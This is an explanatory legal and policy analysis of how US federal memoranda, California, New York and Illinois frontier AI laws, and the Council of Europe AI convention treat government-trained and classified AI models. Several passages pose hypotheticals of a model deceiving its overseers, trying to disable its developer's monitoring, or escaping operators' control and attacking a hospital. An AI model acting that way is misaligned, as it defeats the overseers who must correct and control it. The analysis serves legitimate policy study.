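Federal rules on the government's own AI depend on whether it is part of a national security system. US law uses that term for government information systems involved in intelligence, military command, weapons, cryptology or classified work. Order 14110 already followed this division. It directed the Pentagon to test the use of AI to find software flaws in national security systems, and the Department of Homeland Security to do the same for other government systems. It also excluded AI "used as a component of a national security system" from the red-teaming guidelines it commissioned for developers.

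The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the AI rules for ordinary agencies. Its memo M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which dated from March 2024. Neither M-25-21 nor the later M-26-04 covers national security systems. The memos address how agencies use and buy AI, so even on the civilian side they are no substitute for the reporting of training runs.

The same model can therefore come under different rules at two agencies. The budget office's memo applies if a benefits agency uses it to sort letters, while the security rules, which have changed twice since 2024, apply if an intelligence agency installs it on a classified network.

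### National Security Memorandum 25

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which Order 14110 had called for. The memorandum dealt separately with private companies' models and with the government's own use of AI.

The October 2024 national security memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, the government's main contact for companies on testing. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Within 180 days it was to test at least two frontier models before their public release, provided that developers cooperated. The tests would check whether a model could assist cyber attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models.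 The NSA had 120 days to build classified tests for hacking ability. The Energy Department had 120 days to begin building classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and had to finish its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.

The institute had no such role for the government's own use of AI in national security. Under section 3.3(d), the "agencies considering such use" were responsible for evaluating systems for that purpose. An intelligence agency that built a model therefore also decided whether it was fit to use.

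Two other provisions might have given the institute some information about the state's own models. Agencies that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with it within 30 days, subject to the rules protecting classified information. If this covered agencies' tests of their own models, a civilian body could have learned about those models, although the classification caveat gave agencies ample grounds to refuse. Agencies that developed dual-use models trained substantially on biological or chemical data also had to follow the institute's guidance, but only for models they made "available to the public", so the duty did not cover models kept secret. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have a similar gap because they also depend on release.

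NSM-25 also encouraged the federal government to build its own AI capacity. Where appropriate, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies were to design computing facilities able to use frontier AI. The Energy Department was to run a pilot on "federated AI and data sources" for training, fine-tuning and using models at frontier scale. Federated methods let several data holders contribute to one model without first pooling their data. The pilot instruction shows that by October 2024 federal planners were interested in multi-site training for reasons unrelated to avoiding a regulator.

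### What the 2024 framework controlled

The detailed safeguards were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. It also banned removing humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and under trained supervision.

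Below the bans came "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics for military action, or labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty. Some technical work counted too, including the design of sensitive chemical or biological materials and the release of malware that rewrites itself without human oversight. Before any high-impact use, the agency had to:

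- write an assessment of benefits and risks, and abandon the use if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks that remained
- examine the quality and origin of the data, including training data
- test the system in realistic conditions
- obtain, where practicable, an evaluation by reviewers who had not helped to develop it
- train the operators, then keep monitoring the system

The framework covered AI that the government developed or bought, so a model trained in-house could come under it, but its duties did not start with training. Suppose the NSA had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on intercepted messages. The size of the run would not have mattered, because the framework had no compute threshold. If the agency then used the model to draft summaries for an analyst to check, the framework would probably have done little more than encourage it to follow the safeguards.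 If it used the model to help decide who was a terrorist, the full list of safeguards would have applied. The framework also excluded basic and applied research unless the purpose was to develop a particular application, so an experimental run might never have come under it.

The information agencies gathered mostly stayed within the executive branch. Each agency had to give its own head and the president's national security adviser a yearly list of its high-impact systems. NSM-25 also required the main departments to report to the president annually, for at least five years, on what they had done under the memorandum and its classified annex. The public would have seen only the categories of banned or high-impact use that each department added to the framework's lists.

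These checks were internal, but they kept builders and reviewers partly separate. They also outlasted Order 14110. From January 2025 until June 2026, the framework still formally bound the intelligence agencies, while companies no longer had to report large training runs under that order. During that period, the security agencies were subject to more federal rules on AI risk than the companies that supplied them.

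### The 2026 security memorandum

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the framework, since the framework existed to carry out NSM-25.

Section 2(b) directs the security agencies to start with commercial or open-source AI and adapt it. Where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customise a model or "develop AI technologies internally". Agencies could already do this, and the 2024 framework assumed that some did, but the old inventory and risk assessments are no longer required. The published text does not limit the size of an internal training run or require an agency to notify anyone when it starts one. It does direct agencies to share such technology across the national security enterprise where possible, so other security agencies are likely to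 learn of a successful in-house model, while civilian ones may not.

Section 2(c) requires the security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is that a commander cannot rely on software that a supplier might switch off during an operation. But a commercial developer is also one of the few outsiders able to respond if an agency misuses its model, and this provision takes away its strongest response. The provision could also slow safety work, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw may still offer a fix but must wait for approval to install it.

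Section 3(b) of the memorandum orders agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with firms that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), a reprint of a client alert by the law firm Crowell, describes this provision as aimed at companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products", the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, but must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The published text has no comparable reporting duty for agencies that train very large models.

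The safeguards in the published memorandum are general. Systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since the law already forbids it. The 2024 framework was more useful on this point because it described specific practices, such as inferring religion from biometrics, that an official could recognise without first deciding whether they were lawful.

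The 2026 memorandum still provides for testing but changes the institutions involved. It gave the NSA's director, acting for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security use. It is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which contains the civilian testing centre, and assigns it no task. NSM-25 was addressed to Commerce, among others, and, at least on paper, gave the department's institute access to other agencies' test results.

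The definitions section includes "AI incident response", meaning preparing for and recovering from malfunctions, attacks and data leaks, but the published operative sections never use the phrase. The drafters may have cut a provision and forgotten to remove its definition, or the phrase may be used in the classified annex.

### The governance policy and the classified annex

Most of the replacement for the 2024 framework was to be issued later. Section 3(c) gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the budget office 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". Section 3(d) set the same period for a classified annex. Both were due by 3 September 2026.

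About a week after signing NSPM-11, Trump reconstituted the committee that was to help write the policy. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and its members include representatives of the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA and the budget office. Of these, only the budget office does mainly civilian work. Its involvement matters because the policy is supposed to stay as close as possible to M-25-21, the civilian memo, "to the extent appropriate". That qualification lets the drafters depart from M-25-21 wherever they think the security mission requires it.

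A policy that faithfully copied the civilian rules would still mainly make agencies account for their uses of AI. To cover training runs as well, it would have to add something like the old 10^26 threshold and, more importantly, name who receives the reports, but section 3(c) does not require either.

NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but it required its framework to be public as far as feasible, and the framework was published. The White House instructions for the new policy contain no such requirement, so officials could comply fully with section 3(c) without publishing anything.

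The 2024 framework lapsed when Trump signed NSPM-11, and the budget office's memo still did not apply to national security systems, so neither government-wide set of AI rules covered them until a new policy took effect. The agencies kept their own internal policies, which they were to revise later under NSPM-11, and the Constitution and privacy statutes continued to apply. To avoid the gap, the administration could have left the old framework in force until its successor was ready.

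### Reactions to the 2026 memorandum

According to the memorandum, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy", slowed AI adoption and let agencies depend on single suppliers, while rival states pressed ahead with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It also describes accountability as a chain in which voters choose leaders, leaders direct commanders, and commanders answer for what their people do with AI. On this view, an additional outside reviewer interferes with that democratic chain.

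Much of that is a reasonable argument for speed. The security agencies have often had to use older models than the public, and the memorandum orders procurement changes to close the gap. The accountability argument is weaker for secret programmes, because voters cannot judge a training run they have never heard of and senior leaders depend on what the programme's managers choose to tell them. The 2024 framework tried to reduce that dependence by asking for reviewers who had not worked on the system.

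Commentators broadly agree that the memorandum favors faster adoption of AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes an effort to speed up adoption while protecting the systems from foreign theft and manipulation. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting "cautious governance first" to putting speed first. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, gives a mixed assessment and sets out what Congress should do next. Congress's role is important because only a statute would survive a change of president.

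EPIC is much more hostile and says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. It objects that the text has no equivalent to the old framework, which is true of the document Trump signed, although section 3(c) did order some kind of replacement. The new policy could turn out to be strong, but the government asked people to accept the loss of detailed safeguards before they could see the replacement.

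The 2024 framework and NSPM-11 both state that they create no legally enforceable right against the government. If an agency had ignored the framework's required assessment of a high-impact system, a person affected by the system could not have sued on that basis, though they might have had a claim under the Constitution or a statute.

### Federal checks on companies' models

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers the private sector. It provides for a classified benchmark and 30 days of early government access to companies' new models. The access is voluntary, as CSIS stresses in its analysis of the order.

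The order focuses on companies because they have resources the government lacks. NSM-25 had already noted that the recent shift in AI happened "mostly outside of Government" and that much of the necessary computing power and expertise was in the private sector. An agency also doesn't need an early-access scheme to examine its own model. These are good reasons to start with companies, but having access to a model is not the same as independently judging whether it is safe.

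If cleared officials can evaluate a company's unreleased model against secret criteria, cleared officials from another agency could evaluate the state's own models in the same way, but they have not been instructed to do so.

According to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 as a form of self-policing. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and applies to companies, so it provides no check on models that agencies train themselves. It may also provide little oversight of defence contracts, because an auditor without a security clearance could not examine a company's classified work.

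## State laws on frontier AI and the federal government: California, New York and Illinois

Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, states have written most of the binding American rules for developers of the largest models. California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits.

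No state can give orders to the Pentagon, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not cover federal agencies. The laws have no exemption for national security programmes, but their definitions of a developer exclude those agencies. They still mostly cover the companies that build models for the agencies.

### Whom the three laws bind

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Order 14110. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is a "person" who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenues.

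| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a "person" | Not defined | Nongovernmental bodies only | Nongovernmental bodies only |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement about the company | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
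| Clause on conflict with a federal contract | Yes | No | No |

None of the three state laws requires a company to announce a training run before it starts. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. They must also publish a report on each new model they release, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. A federal agency outside these laws therefore avoids less oversight than a European defence ministry outside the AI Act, because no state would have received advance notice of its training runs even if the laws had applied.

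The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) defines "person" with a list of business forms that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same definition. The NSA is not a nongovernmental organisation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define "person", but courts usually presume that the word does not include a government.

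The revenue test has a similar effect. Intelligence agencies are funded by congressional appropriations, which would not ordinarily be called gross revenue, so a government programme could hardly exceed a revenue threshold. It could exceed a computation threshold, which is how New York originally defined large developers. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how an amendment substituted revenue. The governor signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

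New York's RAISE Act expressly exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI. It does not list federal agencies among the exceptions, presumably because its definition of a person already excludes them.

The contractors that run federal laboratories are in a different position, as they would have been under Commerce's 2024 proposal. Each of the three states hosts at least one such laboratory, including Lawrence Livermore in California, Brookhaven in New York and Argonne in Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws define "person" to include limited liability companies, so they would cover a contractor's training run above 10^26 operations even on federally owned computers.

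The laws also have geographic limits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that they apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer is based. That test covers a public chatbot more easily than a model on a classified network. The RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so it would not apply to a model that a company trained in Virginia for use only by analysts in Maryland.

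### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

The definitions of "catastrophic risk" in all three laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion is narrower than an exemption for national security programmes as such, which none of the laws contains. The term otherwise covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

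If the Air Force lawfully used a company's model in a cyber operation that did $2 billion of damage to an enemy's power grid, the company would not have to treat the operation as a catastrophic risk or report the damage as the result of one. But the exclusion depends on the source of the risk, and the law still covers the model. If the same model escaped its operators' control and attacked a hospital, the company could not easily call that an activity of the federal government.

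Two kinds of incident are reportable regardless of this definition, but only if someone dies or is injured: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, and loss of control over a model. Having a military customer does not change either reporting duty.

The word "lawful" gives a state attorney general some room to argue that an operation broke federal law and so falls outside the exclusion. The attorney general would first have to learn about the operation, then persuade a court to rule on the legality of something the government will probably refuse to discuss.

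### California's clause on federal contracts

California's SB 53 gives way to a frontier developer's contract with a federal government entity, but only as far as the two "strictly" conflict (section 5(d), reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, and neither do the operative sections of the Illinois bill in the version the state's General Assembly published after the Senate vote.

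The act does not define "strictly". The natural reading is that a contract strictly conflicts with SB 53 only if the company cannot obey both, so SB 53 would still apply under most contract terms. A contract that does not mention disclosure creates no conflict. An "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, creates none either, because SB 53 does not limit what customers do. A term excusing the company from reporting to California would also not create a conflict, since the company could still report without breaching it.

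A contract displaces a duty only if it forbids something the act requires or requires something the act forbids. A ban on revealing the customer's name would displace only the part of a report that names the customer. A ban on telling anyone outside the federal government that the model exists would displace the whole report on that model, but would not affect the company's duties for its public models.

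State law and a federal contract could also conflict over control of the model. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, which might promise to withdraw any model that deceives its overseers. If the contract barred the company from disabling the model, as the June 2026 memorandum calls for, and the model began deceiving its overseers, the company could not keep both promises. In California, section 5(d) would let it honor the contract.

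A company in New York or Illinois would have to look to federal law for a way to avoid a reporting duty. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a state duty of care must give way if it conflicts with the precise design the government approved for military equipment. That case was about liability for a helicopter's escape hatch, so applying it to a reporting duty would extend it considerably.

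The California clause is easy to abuse, because the company and the agency write the contract terms that stop the law from applying. The company doesn't have to tell California that it is relying on the clause, and no state official reviews the contract. The main restraint on abuse is that agencies have little reason to bargain for terms that only save a supplier paperwork. A supplier could still offer them a broad secrecy clause, and most agencies would accept it.

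### Why a state could not bind a federal programme anyway

A state law could not bind the NSA even if it named the agency. The supremacy clause in Article VI of the Constitution places federal law above state law. The Supreme Court has derived the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity from this clause, beginning with *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), when it stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank. The modern doctrine bars states from regulating the federal government directly and from discriminating against it or those who do business with it.

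*United States v. Washington* (2022) shows how the ban on discrimination protects contractors. The Hanford site in Washington state made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department uses private contractors to clean up the waste. In 2018 the state made it easier for sick Hanford workers to claim compensation by presuming that certain illnesses came from their work. The presumption covered people who worked at the site for the federal government, mostly through contractors, but not state employees or workers at private sites. The federal government sued because it ultimately pays its contractors' compensation costs.

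Washington State relied on an old federal statute that lets states apply their compensation laws to federal sites as if the sites were private. The Court unanimously rejected this argument because Congress must waive federal immunity clearly, and permission to apply ordinary compensation laws did not clearly include permission to apply a harsher one to federal contractors alone. The Court held the law invalid even though the state's motive was to help people who had worked near radioactive waste.

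An AI law that required reports only from companies training models for the Pentagon would fail for the same reason. The three existing laws avoid this problem because they apply to any developer above the thresholds, whoever its customers are. The Court has let states impose some general duties on military suppliers. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a divided Court upheld a rule requiring out-of-state companies that ship liquor to military bases to file monthly reports with the state. Reporting a dangerous AI model to an emergency office is similar in some ways, but unlike a liquor report, it could involve classified information.

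A neutral state law can still be invalid if it controls how the federal government does its job. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state probably could not enforce its ban on private detention centres against a company running them for immigration authorities. By that reasoning, California could require a contractor to report an accident but could not stop an agency from using a model. A duty to follow a safety framework falls somewhere between the two, depending on what the contractor commits to in the framework.

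New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. In *Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the US Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a contractor building on an Air Force base. A defence contractor could draw only a weak comparison between the disclosure statement and that licence, because the AI laws don't authorise officials to reject a company they consider unfit.

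### A classified variant under SB 53

Suppose a company with revenues of $5 billion trains a public model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It then fine-tunes a copy on secret files under a classified contract, using another 3 × 10^24. SB 53 adds the two figures, so the government's version counts as a frontier model at 3.03 × 10^26. If the company had instead trained a separate model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 operations, the act wouldn't cover that model.

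The company must already have a published safety framework that applies to its frontier models, including the variant, and must follow it in the secret work too. When it publishes documents under this part of the act, it may redact whatever is necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The framework is a limited safeguard here because the state's attorney general has no obvious way to find out whether the company followed it inside a classified facility.

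A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Giving a fine-tuned variant to a federal agency for use counts as deployment if the agency is a "third party", as a customer normally would be, but giving it to the agency mainly for further development or testing does not. If the fine-tuning was substantial, the company must publish a report giving, among other things, the release date, the intended uses and a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may redact nearly all of this. It need not list the special permissions in the contract, because the only restrictions on use that the act requires it to report are "generally applicable" ones.

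Redaction isn't enough if the variant's existence is secret, because even a fully blacked-out report on the company's website would reveal that there is something to hide. The company would then have to rely on a contract term forbidding disclosure or on the federal laws that protect classified information. Separately, under section 5(e) of SB 53, the act does not apply where federal law overrides (pre-empts) it.

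**Internal-use summaries.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The federal agency's use of the variant is not internal use by the company, so most of what the variant does for the government never appears in these summaries. But the company's own engineers might use the variant, for example to write training data in a secure building. If the company assessed the catastrophic risks of that use, it would have to submit a summary.

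The act's redaction rule covers only documents that the company publishes, not these confidential summaries, so the company must send California unredacted summaries unless the contract or federal law forbids it. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. These protections are much weaker than the security clearance required to read classified material. The act does not prescribe how much a summary must contain, so the company could often comply while leaving out the secret details.

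If the variant tried to disable the company's monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. An attempt during a test designed to provoke such behaviour would not count. The report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The company could probably write it without classified information, unless the contract made the incident itself secret.

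If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act doesn't say that this authority must be Californian, so the company could call a federal law enforcement agency with cleared staff. The 15-day report would still be due. California could remove that requirement by designating a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent, which would let companies comply through the federal system alone. New York allows the same route but requires companies to send the state a copy of each report at the same time, so the state would still receive reports of classified incidents.

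SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks if they report dangers to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. A secrecy clause might directly conflict with reporting to the attorney general but would rarely conflict with reporting to a federal authority. An engineer on a classified project who thought the variant was dangerous would therefore usually be safe reporting it to a federal authority.

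The act also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If its classified model had evaded monitoring, the company would take a legal risk by telling the public that none of its models ever had, though it could avoid that risk by not making the claim.

### Auditors without clearances in Illinois

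From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the framework and publication rules. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect national security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, take no notes and maintain confidentiality.

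The Illinois law includes precautions for handling sensitive papers, but it doesn't let a developer withhold a paper altogether because it is classified, and it has no equivalent to California's section 5(d). Federal secrecy law would decide whether an auditor could see classified papers, so an auditor without clearance would have to certify the company's compliance without seeing its work for the intelligence agencies. The auditor could disclose this gap in the report, but the company may redact the published version, and the copy it must send to the state is also redacted. Illinois could fix part of the problem by letting cleared auditors examine classified work and report only whether the company had complied.

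### Federal pre-emption at the end of 2026

Congress could replace all three laws with a federal statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

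The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot repeal statutes. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that treats laws such as Colorado's AI Act as already partly pre-empted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the commission has no authority to pre-empt them. By then Colorado had rewritten its act, before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, so the administration's legal theories remain mostly untested.

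The White House has had more success with state legislators. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that a bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) wrote a draft bill in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering state laws on AI development, which would include most of what SB 53 does. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It covers developers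 that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The word "new" might spare laws that states have already passed, but a company would argue otherwise.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Later that month Trahan published an outline that would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal bill. She had not released the full text, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. At a Washington panel on 1 December, speakers were still arguing over whether Congress should override the states at all (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead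 on AI Regulation*).

According to public summaries, the FRONTIER Act as introduced includes savings clauses that preserve state laws on certain subjects: generally applicable law, rules on those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and state procurement. None of these clauses concerns national security, though a bill can also exempt federal agencies through its definition of a developer, as New York and Illinois do. The rewritten bill might add a national security clause. That choice matters more in Congress than in the California or New York legislature, because Congress can require federal agencies to report their own training runs and arrange for cleared officials to receive the reports.

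## The Council of Europe convention and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The treaty's firmest duties fall on governments, so its national security exemption removes duties that a ministry would otherwise have. The European and American rules on training, by contrast, mostly bind companies, so many of them would not cover a ministry's own model even without an exemption.

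### What the convention asks of governments

Article 3(1) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply it to the AI activities of public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters' commentary, includes model building and fine-tuning among those activities and treats contractors as acting for the authority that hired them. Unlike the EU AI Act's coverage, the convention's does not depend on whether anyone sells the model.

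If a tax authority trained a model to choose whom to investigate for fraud, the convention would require its government to make sure that someone documents the risks, tests the system before first use where appropriate, and gives affected people enough information to contest a decision. An independent body would oversee compliance. The convention is looser for companies acting on their own behalf, since each government declares whether it will apply the same principles to them or take "other appropriate measures".

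The convention has no compute threshold and does not require parties to announce training runs. Even a state that applied it in full to its intelligence service would not have to tell a regulator, under the convention, about a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The state would have to manage and document the model's risks to human rights and give an independent body the power to check that it does. The national security exemption removes those duties.

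### Security, defence and research in Article 3

Article 3 treats national security, national defence and research differently.

| | National security, Article 3(2) | National defence, Article 3(4) | Research and development, Article 3(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | A party may leave it out | Outside the convention for every party | Outside until the system is available for use |
| Condition | Activities respect international law and the state's democratic institutions | None | Testing has no potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
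| What can still apply | The whole convention, if the party chooses | Other international law only | Exchange of information on risks, and rules on design once the system is in use |

A party "shall not be required to apply" the Council of Europe convention to national security activities. A government can still choose to apply it to its intelligence service. If it doesn't, the exemption does not require it to declare this or give reasons.

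The convention excludes defence, and governments cannot opt to include it. A government could still copy the convention's rules into its own military law, but the other parties would have no standing to discuss those domestic rules. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit.

The convention defines neither "national defence" nor "national security", and many programmes fit both. The NSA, for example, is an intelligence agency within the US Department of Defense. If its lawyers classified a training run as a defence matter, the convention's conditions on national security activities would not apply. A government that can use either label therefore has reason to choose defence.

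The convention covers dual-use systems to the extent that a state intends them for purposes other than national security. The Council of Europe's commentary says the security exemption applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, and that ordinary police work stays in scope unless national security is at stake. Recital 24 of the AI Act takes a similar approach. But the convention exempts activities "related to" protecting security interests, a looser standard than the AI Act's "exclusively".

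The research exclusion matters most for training, because training comes before use. The convention would not cover the tax authority's training run unless the authority tested the model on real taxpayers in a way that could affect their rights. Once officials began to use the model, it would in principle also have to comply "in regard to [its] design and development", according to the commentary. The authority would then need records from a period when the convention did not apply, so it would be wise to keep them from the start.

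Parties must also share information, as appropriate, about AI risks that arise "in research contexts", and Article 3(3) expressly preserves this duty for exempt research. The provisions on security and defence contain no similar wording, so a government that found dangerous behaviour in a military model during training would have no duty under the convention to warn other parties.

### Whether anything enforces the condition

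Article 3(2) exempts security activities "with the understanding that" they are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. According to the commentary, an activity that interferes with a human right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the relevant treaty requires it, be necessary and proportionate.

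"Understanding" is an odd word for an obligation. It could mean that a state that spies unlawfully loses the exemption, so that the convention applies to the programme, or it could only refer to duties that states already have under other treaties. The commentary says that exempt activities "must nevertheless" respect international law, but it traces that duty to instruments such as the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It also says that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The second reading therefore seems more likely.

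The convention's bodies could do little under either reading. Its Conference of the Parties consists of government representatives who can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, points out that the Conference is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. Governments must report to it only on how they carry out Article 3(1), which leaves out whatever they have exempted. The independent national bodies required by Article 26 check compliance with "the obligations in this Convention", and a state relying on the exemption will say that it has no such obligations for the exempted activities.

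Enforcement has to come from outside the AI convention, mainly from the European Court of Human Rights, which can hear complaints against any of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court found that Britain's regime for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan, which have signed the convention but are not members of the Council.

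A case in a human rights court also requires a person whose rights a state has infringed. A ministry that trained a model on intercepted phone calls might face a case, but one that trained on licensed text would not interfere with anyone's privacy, however large the training run. This requirement can therefore limit the data a state uses to train a secret model, but it does little to limit the scale of training.

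The reference to democratic institutions might add slightly more. If national law gave a parliamentary committee the right to know about intelligence programmes, an agency that hid a training run from the committee would breach the condition. The commentary ties this part to each state's own legislation, so it adds nothing in a country without such a committee.

### Who wanted the exemption

The European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an interview-based study by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. After securing the wider exclusion in the AI Act, the EU's governments gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention.

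American officials argued that the convention should cover national security. They thought that binding rules on security uses would keep out governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, because those governments would not accept them. They also thought that democracies should not invoke national security to excuse themselves from a standard they wanted the world to adopt. The Americans gave way when it became clear that the EU and other states could not change their position. Hoxtell's account of the Americans' motives rests on two interviews, so it may be too favorable to them.

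The argument about China is the weaker one, because the convention lets existing parties veto new members that did not help draft it. The argument about standards has held up better, although the same administration soon wrote separate rules for its own security agencies.

The United States refused to accept binding rules on private firms, which Congress had not agreed to regulate. Canada, Japan and the UK backed it, and the treaty left those rules out. Each of the two main negotiators thus kept out of the treaty the area it could not regulate at home.

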